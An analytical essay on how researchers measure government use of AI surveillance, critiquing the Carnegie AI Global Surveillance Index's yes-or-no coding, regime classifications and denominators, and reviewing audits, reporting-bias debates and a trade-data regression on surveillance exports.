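# Measuring how governments use AI surveillance, and why counting adopters does not do it

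## What an index of AI surveillance adopters records

Police forces, intelligence services and border agencies use AI surveillance to do work that officers once did by hand. The software matches faces in video against a database of photographs, reads number plates, forecasts where crimes will happen or sifts social media posts. Both democracies and dictatorships buy these systems. Agencies seldom publish what they own or how they run it, so researchers who want to compare countries often use an adoption count, which marks each country yes or no according to whether public evidence shows that its government has acquired the technology.

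The AI Global Surveillance Index (AIGS index) counts the countries that use AI surveillance. In its first edition, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a working paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Steven Feldstein (2019) reported that 51 percent of liberal democracies deployed AI surveillance, compared with 41 percent of electoral democracies, 41 percent of electoral autocracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. Feldstein described liberal democracies as "major users" of the technology, and other writers repeated the description. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of AI ethics in China and the European Union, quotes all four percentages to support it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites Feldstein's finding that the technology is spreading faster than experts had understood, and raises the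 concern that law and ethics have not kept pace.

"Users" is a stronger word than the data can bear, as the way Feldstein built the index makes clear.

### How Feldstein built the index

Feldstein started with a list of countries from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg research project that scores countries on many aspects of democracy. The list leaves out states with fewer than 250,000 people. He also dropped the Palestinian Territories and Zanzibar, which outside sources treat inconsistently, and ended with 176 countries.

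One full-time researcher, with volunteer help, went through open sources country by country, in English and other languages, including news articles, company documents, academic papers, reports by non-governmental organisations and submissions from experts. Feldstein sorted the sources into three tiers of reliability. The first tier was large international outlets such as the *New York Times* and the *Economist*, and the second was major national media. The third was blog posts, web articles and other thinly sourced material, which counted only when several sources corroborated it. The tiers rate only how believable a report is, so even a first-tier story may establish no more than that a city signed a contract.

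This reading produced one yes-or-no variable for each technology, recording whether its presence in the country is documented. A single city's project therefore counts the same as a nationwide network. The evidence for France, for example, includes a camera system in Marseille and another that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, gave to the northern town of Valenciennes as a showcase.

A "no" is harder to interpret than a "yes" because it can reflect missing evidence. Eight countries, including Belarus, Hungary and Turkmenistan, had circumstantial or anecdotal signs of AI surveillance, but Feldstein left them out because there was too little verifiable data. The dates are also imprecise. Most sources come from 2017 to 2019, a few go back to 2012, and Feldstein considers it nearly impossible to establish which systems were running in a given year. A "yes" therefore means that a credible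 source reported the technology in the country at some point in that period.

The index also names the companies that sold the equipment, which is more detail than its yes-or-no entries give. In 2019 Chinese firms supplied AI surveillance technology in 63 countries, Huawei alone in at least 50, and American firms in 32. Many governments bought from several suppliers. Saudi Arabia's entry lists Huawei and Hikvision from China, IBM from the United States and NEC from Japan, among others.

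### The technologies and the totals

Safe city platforms are urban networks of cameras and other sensors that feed a command centre in real time. City governments also buy "smart city" systems to manage traffic or energy, but the index covers platforms directly linked to public security. Huawei says its project in Nairobi includes 1,800 high-definition cameras, 200 traffic surveillance systems and a national police command centre serving more than 9,000 officers.

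Facial recognition systems compare faces in still or moving images with a database, usually to identify someone. Some only estimate the age or mood of a crowd. Smart policing systems feed large amounts of data into an algorithm to guide patrols, support investigations or predict offences. This category is very wide. Feldstein illustrates it with PredPol, an American program that forecasts crime in 500-by-500-foot squares, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, China. The platform combines camera footage with checkpoint scans and health, banking and legal records, and security forces detain the people it flags.

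Feldstein's (2022) second edition, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, added social media surveillance, in which algorithms automatically monitor millions of online messages.

| Technology | 2019, of 176 countries | 2022, of 179 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Safe city platforms | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 (53 elsewhere in the same paper) | 69 |
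| Social media surveillance | not covered | 38 |
| At least one of these | 75 | 97 |

The number of adopters rose from 75 countries (43 percent of those covered) to 97 (54 percent). Some of that increase may be real spread, since the index recorded more countries using each of the three original technologies. But the 2022 edition also added a fourth way for a country to qualify, widened its title to include "big data", and drew on three more years of sources, so the increase is a poor estimate of how fast governments were buying.

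The 2019 paper deliberately excludes what Feldstein calls enabling technologies, such as cloud computing, which surveillance systems need but which have many other uses. It puts automated border control in the same class, and the 2022 edition also excludes automated airport gates. A country could therefore scan every arriving passenger's face and still not be recorded as using facial recognition. The 2022 edition also excludes surveillance in private spaces such as malls and hospitals.

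The 2022 description is inconsistent about what a mark means. It first describes the 97 countries as those whose governments "have acquired" surveillance capabilities, and a little later as countries "actively using" the technology. The method supports the first wording, but it supports the second only where a source happened to describe a system in operation.

### The regime types behind the percentages

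The names of the four regime types come from *Regimes of the World (RoW)* by Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), which is based on V-Dem's data. A closed autocracy has no real multiparty election for the chief executive or the legislature. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but irregularities or limits on parties and freedoms keep rulers from being accountable to voters. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and the freedoms of expression and association that make them meaningful. A liberal democracy also has effective oversight of the executive by courts and legislature, protection of individual liberties and the rule of law.

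Lührmann and colleagues turn these definitions into numerical thresholds. To count as a democracy, a country must score above 2 on V-Dem's measures of multiparty competition and of election fairness, which run from 0 to 4, and above 0.5 on its Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. To count as a liberal democracy, it must also score above 0.8 on an index of liberal institutions and above 3 on access to justice and on transparent law enforcement.

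Feldstein's 2019 index used V-Dem's names for regime types but not its criteria. According to the notes to the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, the web page for the index, it assigned each country's type from the equally weighted average of its democracy scores from Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit and V-Dem. Countries averaging below 2.5 were closed autocracies and those at 8 or more were liberal democracies, with the line between electoral autocracy and electoral democracy at 5. This average does not show whether a country holds multiparty elections, which is what separates closed from electoral autocracies in V-Dem's scheme. The choice of method can change a country's type, as it did for Singapore, which was an electoral democracy in the 2019 index and an electoral autocracy after Feldstein switched to V-Dem's own classification in 2022.

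The groups are also small. The 2019 appendix lists 20 liberal democracies, 25 electoral democracies, 20 electoral autocracies and 10 closed autocracies with AI surveillance. The published percentages imply that the full groups had 39, 61, 49 and 27 members, which add up to the 176 countries covered. The well-known contrast between liberal democracies and closed autocracies is therefore between 20 countries out of 39 and 10 out of 27. Four more documented adopters among the closed autocracies would have eliminated it.

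In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, written in May 2022, Feldstein counted 52 liberal or electoral democracies among the 97 adopters in the 2022 edition. This gives the share of adopters that are democracies, whereas the 51 percent from 2019 was the share of liberal democracies that are adopters. The 2022 share depends heavily on how many democracies there are in the world. The matching figure for 2019 would be 45 of 75, but the classification changed between the editions, so the two figures do not reliably show a trend.

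Regime labels also change over time. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies at the end of 2025. Five of the 20 liberal democracies recorded as adopters in the 2019 index are now classed as electoral democracies: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Malta and Mauritius. Recalculating the 2019 shares with today's labels would therefore give different results from the same surveillance data.

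### What Feldstein declined to measure

Feldstein acknowledges the index's limits. It does not distinguish lawful from unlawful surveillance or link any system to a harmful outcome. It also does not measure how much each government uses these tools, so a government that uses them extensively looks the same as one that barely uses them. Feldstein adds that governments and companies hide what they have, which makes it hard to know in some cases whether the AI is "more speculative than real".

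Feldstein left out a scale deliberately. He argued that so little was known about how countries used the technology that scoring their relative use would introduce "a significant level of researcher bias". This worry is reasonable, because a researcher with forty articles about one country and two about another would have to fill the gap with a general impression of each government. The score would then partly measure that impression. Recording only whether a country had the technology reduced guesswork for a project with one full-time researcher.

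Denmark and Saudi Arabia both have a yes for all three technologies in the 2019 index. Nord and colleagues place Denmark among the three most democratic countries in the world in 2025 and Saudi Arabia among the least democratic. In his own paper, Feldstein names Saudi Arabia, with China and Russia, as a government exploiting AI for mass surveillance. He evidently saw a large difference between Denmark and Saudi Arabia, but the index has no column for it, so a reader who takes the percentages as amounts of surveillance will miss it.

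Feldstein attributes the difference to what the paper calls quality of governance. In his view, whether a government uses these tools for repression depends most on its record of human rights violations, its rule-of-law traditions and the independence of the institutions that hold it to account. Regime type does much less to predict which governments buy the tools; military spending is a better predictor. The claim about governance is plausible, but the index cannot test it because it does not measure abuse. The support comes from Feldstein's earlier research, cited in his 2022 essay, that found a strong relationship between curbs on political liberties and later abuse of surveillance technology. He also writes in the 2019 paper that even democracies with strong legal traditions and robust oversight frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes.

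### Five quantities in one camera network

People who consult a count of AI surveillance adopters often want to know something other than what it records. Belgrade, the Serbian capital, can help distinguish these questions. Around 2019, plans for Huawei's safe city project there included 1,000 high-definition cameras at 800 locations, with software to recognise faces and number plates.

Adoption means that the authorities have acquired the technology. Credible reports of the deal with Huawei are enough to establish this for Belgrade, so the index includes Serbia.

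Capability is what a government could do with the systems and skills it has, whether or not it does it. Could the Belgrade police follow one named person across the city for an afternoon? That depends on whether the software works in poor light, how many residents' photographs are in the database, and whether trained staff are at the screens. Purchases often disappoint on this score. Feldstein mentions a smart city project in Kenya that had barely got off the ground after thirteen years, and puts such shortfalls down to possible gaps in capacity, expertise and compatibility between systems. (Whether a working network reduces crime is a further question again. Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and total crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years.)

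Intensity of use is how much the authorities run the system, relative to population. For Belgrade, a suitable measure would be annual face searches per 100,000 residents. Suppose one city searches its footage fifty times a year, after serious crimes, and another with identical cameras checks every passer-by against a watchlist. The two cities would score the same on a count of adopters, and even on a count of cameras.

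Abuse is surveillance that fails the human rights tests of legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. For example, it would be abuse for the police to run the faces of peaceful protesters through the database to list government critics. Serbian commentators feared something similar, that the network would be used to curb dissent. Abuse does not necessarily increase with intensity, since a single search for a journalist's source can be an abuse and a very large number of number-plate checks for stolen cars may be lawful.

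Legal constraint and oversight together make up the fifth quantity, although a country can have one without the other. A Serbian law would be a constraint if it allowed face searches only for listed serious crimes and required the police to delete footage after a fixed number of days. A court that had to approve each search would provide oversight, as would an outside inspector who could read the search logs and get a remedy for anyone wrongly targeted. Scrutiny by citizens is valuable but differs from oversight. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian civil society group, put stickers reading "under surveillance" on Belgrade's camera poles, with a code linking to its website, but it has no power to open the search logs.

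Regime type is a poor proxy for this fifth quantity. Lührmann and colleagues' definition of a liberal democracy includes effective courts and an effective legislature, so the finding that liberal democracies oversee their surveillance better would be partly true by definition. The proxy would also hide the case that matters most to a resident of such a country, in which judges and legislators check the executive well in general but have never examined the police's face-search system.

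## Checking what the entries count

A count of adopters can be wrong even about adoption. Before relying on one, a reader should check whether each entry really is the technology it names, whether a yes still distinguishes one country from another, which countries a published percentage covers, and whether some governments' purchases become public more easily than others'. The AIGS index, or someone's use of it, has had problems on all four points. Outsiders can run these checks because Feldstein put his source material in an open online library.

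### Ordinary cameras and a private mall

IPVM, a trade publication that covers the video surveillance industry, audited the 2019 edition in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*. Its staff checked the sources behind particular entries and found that several described no AI. Two were case studies from 2009, one from China and one from South Korea, in which the camera maker Axis advertised simple network cameras. A third, from Argentina in 2013, also showed Axis supplying only basic cameras. For the United States, the evidence on the company Infinova was an undated case study of conventional cameras on the Los Angeles Metro.

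Other sources had nothing to do with government surveillance. Canada's file included a news report about shopping malls testing facial recognition, a Microsoft document about Canadian AI development, and a description of sensors that detect leaks in water pipes in the city of Markham.

Feldstein accepted part of this. He told IPVM that the mall system should not have been included because a private developer ran it, and he removed it. He also removed the Axis material. He defended his handling of Markham, saying he had tagged the article "smart city" only to note that the system existed, and that an article with that tag counted towards the index only if it was also tagged "safe city". Canada had no mark in the "safe city" column. He renamed the "smart city" tag "smart city (non-surveillance)" to prevent the same misreading.

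IPVM found errors in the index but does not name any country that should be removed from it. A yes usually rests on several sources, so removing a bad one can leave the mark unchanged. China, for example, would still count as an adopter without the 2009 brochure that was misread. In Argentina, another company had supplied number-plate recognition along with the Axis cameras, and whether that makes the project AI surveillance depends on the definition. IPVM chose its examples to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Estimating one would not take long. The 2022 edition has only 249 yes marks across its four technologies, so two people could independently recheck each one against its sources, then publish how many were supported and how often they disagreed.

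The "key companies" column had more serious problems. IPVM pointed out that China's entry listed Axis, which has a negligible presence there, and left out Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition firm that did 95 percent of its business in China. The American entry omitted BriefCam, which by IPVM's account was the AI service that US police departments used most. SenseTime, then the world's most highly valued AI start-up, had the Chinese government as a major customer but was listed only under Mongolia. Feldstein replied that he did not want to drop companies completely but wanted to be accurate about who supplied what. IPVM sympathised and admitted that even its own staff would find it hard to name the key companies in more than 70 countries.

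Corrections also don't reach every copy of the index, so anyone reusing it needs to know which version they have. In a copy of Feldstein's working paper hosted by Carnegie, the appendix still names Axis under Argentina, Brazil, China and South Korea, and Pelco under the United States. IPVM had also objected to the Pelco entry, because the only evidence was a press release about a partnership with IBM and a market report that merely mentioned Pelco.

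An entry can also go out of date even if the researcher read the source correctly. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024) describes Singapore's 2018 plan to put facial recognition cameras in lampposts across the country. Better batteries and 5G networks then let the government switch to mobile sensors and cameras, with AI analysing the data. A researcher who coded the 2018 announcements would correctly list Singapore but record the lamppost cameras instead of the mobile system.

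### When nearly every country is a yes

IPVM's complaint about ordinary cameras implies that the index counts too much, but its other main complaint was that the total of 75 countries was far too low. Hikvision, the Chinese camera manufacturer, had made AI a standard part of its range and was selling it in virtually every country. Anyone in the United States could go to an online shop and buy a facial recognition model that Hikvision had deployed in Xinjiang. The company had taken an AI roadshow to 71 cities in 20 European countries, and to ten more cities in South Africa. Dozens of other Chinese manufacturers offered similar products, some through Amazon and AliExpress.

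If IPVM is right, finding the missing adopters would make the index more accurate but less useful for comparing countries. A yes-or-no measure distinguishes two countries only when one is a yes and the other a no. With 97 adopters among 179 countries, as in the 2022 edition, it distinguishes 97 × 82, or 7,954, of the 15,931 possible pairs. That is about half, which is close to the most a yes-or-no measure can achieve. With 170 adopters, it would distinguish 170 × 9, or 1,530 pairs, which is under a tenth. If all 179 countries were adopters, the index would be correct but would give no information about how governments differ.

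Feldstein replied that he wanted to document surveillance that governments use at scale, a narrower subject than cameras on the market, though it covered more than video. "Several standalone cameras purchased by a police department doesn't tell much," he wrote to IPVM, whereas 1,000 facial recognition cameras in a capital city, linked to an operations centre, would tell more.

The first half of the reply is sound. IPVM showed that governments could buy AI cameras almost anywhere, but not that they had bought them. A roadshow is evidence that a company wants customers, and a camera sold online may be installed at a warehouse. The part about scale is weaker because the coding rule sets no minimum size. A police force with six AI cameras would qualify if a newspaper had reported on them.

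Writing the threshold into the rule would fix this. An index could require, for example, at least 100 cameras with face matching connected to one police control room, and fewer countries would then count as adopters. But many sources give no numbers, so a coder would have to leave more countries blank. An easier remedy is to report each technology separately and track which ones become too common to distinguish between countries. In the 2022 edition, social media surveillance was still far from that point at 38 countries, while facial recognition had already reached 78. Prices have been falling, so a technology that distinguishes between countries now may not do so in five years.

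### Finding the denominator

In October 2026 Datawrapper, a company that makes charting software, published a chart showing that 95 percent of liberal democracies use facial recognition and 91 percent use smart policing. Both figures are far higher than Feldstein's 2019 finding that 51 percent of liberal democracies used AI surveillance of any kind.

The chart's percentages for liberal democracies were probably calculated from a group of 22 countries. V-Dem counted 34 liberal democracies in 2021, according to the University of Gothenburg, and Feldstein used that year's classifications for his second edition. Each percentage must be a whole number of countries divided by the size of the group, and no number out of 34 rounds to 95 percent, since 32 gives 94 and 33 gives 97. The smallest group that can produce both 95 and 91 percent has 22 members, with 21 using facial recognition and 20 using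 smart policing. The next smallest has 43, which is more than V-Dem counted worldwide.

So the chart almost certainly divides by 22, most likely the number of liberal democracies already in the index as adopters. This assumes that the chart rounds to whole percentages and uses one group for both figures. Counting the liberal democracies in the 2022 data file would show whether 22 is right. The slip is easy to make because Feldstein gives detailed entries for the 97 adopters, and a chart maker who groups those entries by regime type leaves out the other 82 countries.

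The 95 percent figure covers only liberal democracies with some form of AI surveillance, nearly all of which have facial recognition. Across all 34 liberal democracies, 62 percent have facial recognition and 59 percent have smart policing. Readers can quickly check any chart based on the 2022 edition for this mistake. Facial recognition appears in 44 percent of all the countries covered but in 80 percent of the adopters, so if the bars for the four regime types cluster around 80 percent, the chart leaves out the non-adopters.

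Feldstein's count of 52 democracies among the 97 adopters also has to be divided by the number of democracies in the world before it can show whether democracies are more likely to adopt. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2022*, by Boese and colleagues, counted 55 electoral democracies and 34 liberal ones, which leaves 90 autocracies among the 179 countries. The table's figure of 22 liberal democracies is inferred from Datawrapper's chart, and the other rows are calculated by subtraction.

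| Regime type in 2021 | Countries | Adopters in the 2022 edition | Share adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | 34 | 22 (inferred) | 65% |
| Electoral democracies | 55 | 30 (inferred) | 55% |
| All democracies | 89 | 52 | 58% |
| All autocracies | 90 | 45 | 50% |

The share of documented adopters is eight percentage points higher among democracies than among autocracies. That is a much milder finding than 95 percent, and eight more documented adopters among the autocracies would eliminate the gap.

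Which countries count as "major users" also depends on how one sorts them. In his 2022 essay, Feldstein picked out 67 "swing states", meaning weak democracies and hybrid regimes, and found AI surveillance in 44 of them, or 66 percent, compared with 47 percent of the remaining countries. On this grouping, the major users are the countries in the middle. Feldstein chose the 67 partly on his own qualitative judgement, so the figure deserves some caution, though he published both numbers and the full list of countries.

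### Which countries get documented

*Freedom on the Net 2018*, a survey of internet freedom by the American organisation Freedom House, found that 18 of the 65 countries it covered had obtained AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies. About a year later, Feldstein found that 47 of the same 65 had done so, and wrote that the number had "risen". But Feldstein was looking specifically for this technology, while Freedom House was surveying internet freedom in general. That difference in effort may well explain more of the increase than new purchases do, though some governments surely did sign contracts in those months.

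The same thing can happen between countries. If there are no false entries, the documented share of adopters in a group equals the true share multiplied by the chance that a real adopter leaves public evidence. Suppose that 60 percent of both liberal democracies and closed autocracies had AI surveillance in 2019. If evidence surfaced for 85 percent of the democratic adopters and 62 percent of the autocratic ones, a careful researcher would report 51 percent and 37 percent, the figures Feldstein published. The 60, 85 and 62 are invented, but nothing in the index can rule them out.

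Human rights scholars have argued over this kind of reporting bias for more than a decade. Many of their statistics come from coders who read the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department and score each country. Clark and Sikkink, in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* (2013), warned that these reports had grown longer and better informed over the years. A coder who reads more about torture may give a country a worse score even though its police torture no more people than before. Clark and Sikkink called such patterns information effects because they come from how people gather and interpret evidence, not from what governments do. Richards, who helped create a dataset they criticised, called the effects a myth in a 2016 reply.

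Fariss, in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), tried to correct for the problem statistically. He argued that monitors look harder than they used to, look in more places and count more kinds of act as abuse, which raises the standard of accountability. He treated each country's respect for rights as a latent variable, which nobody can observe directly but a model can estimate from several indicators. A country's score on an indicator depends on where its latent value falls among a set of cut-points. Fariss let the cut-points move from year to year for scores coded from annual reports. He held them fixed for records of genocide and other mass killing, which researchers revise as new evidence comes to light. Estimated respect for human rights improved over the decades when some cut-points could move, but looked flat when all of them were fixed.

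Cingranelli and Filippov objected in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018) that the data on mass killings alone produced the upward trend. They replaced the data on lesser violations, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got the same trend. When they let all the indicators influence the result in a similar way, the improvement vanished. Fariss (2019) answered that the rising standard affects how monitors write the reports, so examining how academics code the finished reports cannot detect it.

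The random-number test is hard to dismiss, whatever one thinks of the trend. A correction for reporting bias needs an anchor, an indicator whose coverage has stayed constant, and the result depends heavily on that anchor. Counts of AI surveillance have no agreed anchor. Customs records of camera shipments might work for some countries, since they do not depend on a free press, but they would contain little information about software and none about who ended up with the cameras. Using massacres to calibrate a measure of torture has much the same problem.

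For surveillance, the bias is probably towards open countries. Feldstein cites a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and a *BuzzFeed News* investigation as evidence of how widely American agencies use facial recognition. Turkmenistan has no equivalent of either source. Where reporters are free to investigate, they can also uncover surveillance that was meant to be secret. Baltimore's police flew a surveillance plane over the city without telling residents, and a journalist's investigation made this public in 2016.

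Openness is a matter of degree. Eduardo Ferreyra of the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles, an Argentine rights group, reports that governments avoid publishing surveillance contracts and delay or ignore requests for information. Democracy Digest summarises his advice to researchers facing these obstacles, which includes sharing the work among several organisations and cooperating closely with independent journalists. This advice is most useful in countries that have independent journalists.

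Feldstein left some countries out in 2019 because he lacked verifiable data, and the examples he gave fit the pattern. V-Dem classified Angola, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Hungary, Tunisia and Turkmenistan as autocracies for 2021, and Peru and Sri Lanka as electoral rather than liberal democracies. These eight may not be typical of all the countries he left out, but they hint that the missing entries are mostly outside the liberal democracies.

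Vendors also bias the count through what they publish. Feldstein was struck by how many of the safe city case studies on Huawei's website concerned towns in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. A company looking for customers has good reason to display its European clients, and each case study is an easy source for an index to use. IPVM thought Feldstein's ranking of companies by number of countries largely reflected Huawei and IBM's better documentation of their city projects compared with their rivals.

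Some pressures have the opposite effect. A government that wants to frighten people will advertise its cameras, and people Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines described the Chinese system there as mostly "security theater" meant to intimidate. Intelligence agencies in democracies also conceal some of what they do. On balance, a free press and public procurement records probably inflate the democratic share, but nobody has measured by how much, so subtracting a few points from the democracies to compensate would be a guess.

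To show how hard it was to search each country, an index maker can publish the number of sources, the languages searched and whether procurement records are open. The index can also split "no" into two answers, one for countries where a proper search found nothing and one for countries where a proper search was impossible. In sub-Saharan Africa, for example, Feldstein found AI surveillance in less than a quarter of countries and attributed this to technological underdevelopment. That explanation is reasonable, but thin local coverage of police contracts would produce the same low figure.

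A second team could also repeat the search without seeing the first team's list. Suppose the first team finds 40 adopters in a group of countries and the second finds 36, with 30 on both lists. The second team has found three-quarters of the first team's adopters. If it has also found three-quarters of all adopters, the true total is 48. The two lists together name 46, so both teams missed about two. Repeating this separately for countries with and without open procurement records would give a rough documentation rate for each group. However, the method assumes that the two teams' omissions are unrelated. Two teams reading the same newspapers will both miss a system that no newspaper has reported, so in closed countries the estimated total is a minimum.

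## Separating wealth from regime type

Even if a count of adopters were complete and accurate, comparing the percentages of democracies and autocracies that appear in it could mislead people, because democracies are richer on average and rich governments buy more technology of most kinds. Wealth would then be a confounder, a factor that affects both things being compared and so distorts the apparent link between them.

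An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. In a set of 200 countries, income alone decides how likely a government is to buy AI surveillance. Whatever their politics, 60 percent of high-income governments buy it, and 30 percent of low-income governments do.

| | Democracies adopting | Autocracies adopting |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 42 of 70 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Low income | 9 of 30 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
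| All | 51 of 100 (51%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

Democracies lead by 15 points overall, close to the real gap in the 2019 AIGS index between liberal democracies (51 percent) and closed autocracies (37 percent). But within each income group, democracies and autocracies do not differ. The overall gap exists only because 70 of the democracies are rich, compared with 20 of the autocracies. If half the democracies and half the autocracies were rich, both rates would be 45 percent.

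The same arithmetic can hide a difference in the opposite direction. If adoption among the low-income autocracies rose from 30 to 40 percent, autocracies would adopt at least as often as democracies at both income levels, but democracies would still lead overall, by 51 percent to 44.

Wealth can distort a comparison of adoption across regime types only if it is correlated with both adoption and regime type. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) supports the link with adoption for AI in general. It finds that the share of a country's people who use AI rises with GDP per head, as do access to electricity, internet access and digital skills. These figures describe residents, and police forces may buy AI differently, but police forces also need electricity, networks and skilled staff.

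It is easy to sort the countries in the AIGS index by regime type and World Bank income class, but some cells of the resulting table would be nearly empty. Rich closed autocracies are mostly Gulf monarchies, and few poor countries are liberal democracies. A regression can still produce an estimate by fitting one relationship to all the countries at once, but where there are hardly any countries to compare, that relationship is an assumption.

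### A database of export deals

The most detailed attempt to separate regime type from wealth grew out of the AIGS index. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) started with the 1,300 citations in Feldstein's 2019 bibliography. Software extracted the exporting country, the importing country, the company and the year from each source, and a research assistant checked the results. Only 313 of the citations described an international deal. This doesn't discredit the index, because a source can document a camera system without describing a sale across a border.

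The economists then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm named in Feldstein's paper, and added a list of 2,878 surveillance AI companies from a commercial financial database. They ended with 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. As a test for missed deals, they read all 206 of the Google sources that the software had rejected and found two that it should have kept. (The paper was still unpublished in November 2025, when a CV posted by Kao (2025) listed an invitation to resubmit it to the *American Economic Review*.)

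The database differs from the AIGS index in two ways. Beraja and colleagues include sales to private firms because they reason that many of these firms are subcontractors for the state, though they also report results for "smart city" deals alone. And they divide countries by their score on Polity, an older democracy scale that runs from −10 to 10, instead of by V-Dem's four regime types. Countries at 7 or above count as strong democracies, and all the rest, from flawed democracies to dictatorships, form one group of "autocracies and weak democracies".

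Among the 100 largest economies, strong democracies averaged 18.2 import deals and the other countries averaged 8.5. But the strong democracies also had larger economies. Their average natural logarithm of GDP was 25.9, compared with 24.8 for the others, which means the typical strong democracy had an economy about three times as large, roughly $180 billion against $60 billion. A few very heavy importers also raise the average for strong democracies, since the standard deviation in that group is 32.3, nearly twice the mean.

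Strong democracies averaged 2.4 deals with American firms, against 0.8 for the other group. They averaged fewer deals with Chinese firms than the other group did, 1.6 against 2.2, even before any adjustment for the size of the economy.

### Reading the regression

To adjust for size, Beraja and colleagues estimate an equation in which each observation is a combination of an exporting country, an importing country and a technology:

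trade = β₀ + β₁ × (importer is an autocracy or weak democracy) + β₂ × (technology is surveillance AI) + β₃ × (both) + controls + error

The outcome, trade, is 1 if the exporter sold that technology to the importer and 0 otherwise. The bracketed terms are also 1 or 0. The technologies are surveillance AI and categories of advanced goods from United Nations trade statistics, chosen to match fields such as robotics, drones and genomics. The basic version controls for the GDP of both countries and the distance between them.

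Because the outcome is 1 or 0, each coefficient is a change in the probability of trade. β₁ is −0.038, which means that, with GDP held constant, autocracies and weak democracies are 3.8 percentage points less likely than other importers to buy the other advanced technologies from a given exporter. β₂ is −0.375, which reflects how much rarer surveillance AI deals are than deals for those technologies. The paper's claim that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI" is based on β₃, which is +0.033.

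Adding the coefficients gives the probability of trade for each group, in percentage points relative to a strong democracy importing other technology.

| Importer | Other advanced technology | Surveillance AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong democracies | 0 | −37.5 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | −3.8 | −38.0 |
| Gap between the groups | −3.8 | −0.5 |

Once GDP is in the equation, the gap for surveillance AI is β₁ + β₃, or half a percentage point in favour of the democracies, so the two groups are about equally likely to import it. With added controls for borders, trade agreements, language, religion or geography, the gap stays between −0.2 and −0.6 points, and for smart city deals alone it is zero. Controlling for GDP therefore removes the democratic lead of 18.2 deals to 8.5 but does not produce an autocratic one. Autocracies and weak democracies import an "excess" of surveillance AI only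 relative to their other high-tech imports, which are low.

Even that relative excess may be partly an effect of measuring in percentage points. The regression covers 402,300 combinations, or about 23,000 pairs of countries for each technology. Even if each of the 1,636 deals joined a different pair, surveillance AI would link only about 7 percent of them. For other advanced technology, the rate among strong democracies must be around 40 percent, given the 37.5-point difference, so a shortfall of 3.8 points is about a tenth. If autocracies and weak democracies were also a tenth less likely to buy surveillance AI, starting from a rate of 4 percent, their shortfall would be 0.4 points. β₃ would then be +0.034, almost exactly the published figure, even though these governments had no particular preference for surveillance. The 4 percent is a guess, but any low figure gives a similar result.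 Estimating the equation in ratios would show how much of the excess remains.

The summary in the paper's 2023 version made the narrower claim that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI from China. That claim has firmer support.

### Chinese exports

When Beraja and colleagues restrict the equation to Chinese exports, β₁ is close to zero, at −0.004, which means China sells most advanced technologies about equally to both groups of countries. β₃ is 0.222, with a standard error of 0.103. (The standard error measures the uncertainty of an estimate, and by convention an estimate about twice its standard error is distinguishable from zero.) The two coefficients add up to a gap of nearly 22 percentage points, so the difference is absolute and not just relative to other technologies. For American exports, β₃ is −0.015 with a standard error of 0.077, so there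 is no detectable tilt.

The economists tested several other explanations for the Chinese pattern. One was that American firms had refused to sell to autocracies, leaving those markets to Chinese firms. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced some restriction on such sales, the first in 2018. When the economists used only deals from before 2018, the Chinese estimate fell to 0.166, with a standard error of 0.099. American exports in that period already leaned towards strong democracies, so the companies' later policies can't have created the difference between Chinese and American exports.

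Another check used only the deals from Feldstein's bibliography. Its four estimates for China match those of the pre-2018 check to the third decimal place. Two different samples are unlikely to give such similar estimates, so one set was probably copied into the wrong table, and it would be safer to rerun either check before relying on it.

Cheap credit is another possible explanation. Feldstein reported that Chinese firms often offer soft loans with their products, and named Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as countries that might not otherwise have access to the technology. Uganda agreed to buy a facial recognition system from Huawei for $126 million. If such loans are common, a buyer's own wealth matters less. But Beraja and colleagues found no sign that countries receiving more total Chinese aid were more likely to import China's surveillance AI, and including aid barely changed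 the estimate for regime type. A narrower measure of Chinese finance had a small positive association of 3.6 points, with a standard error of 2.1, which leaves the question open.

### Imports in years of unrest

Comparing a country with itself over time avoids much of the problem of wealth. For example, comparing Uganda's purchases in calm and turbulent years leaves out the lasting difference in wealth between Uganda and Norway. Beraja and colleagues used this method to study purchases of Chinese surveillance AI. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from the world's news, and controlled for changes common to all countries in a given year.

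In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7.3-point increase in the probability of importing surveillance AI from China in the same year. The standard error is 4.1 points, which leaves the result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Adding controls for each country's trend, total trade and GDP raises the estimate to between 9.4 and 9.7 points, right at the threshold. Imports were not unusually high in the two years before the unrest, as they might have been if governments had bought cameras because they expected it. Strong democracies showed no increase, with an estimate of −5.5 points and a standard error of 4.9.

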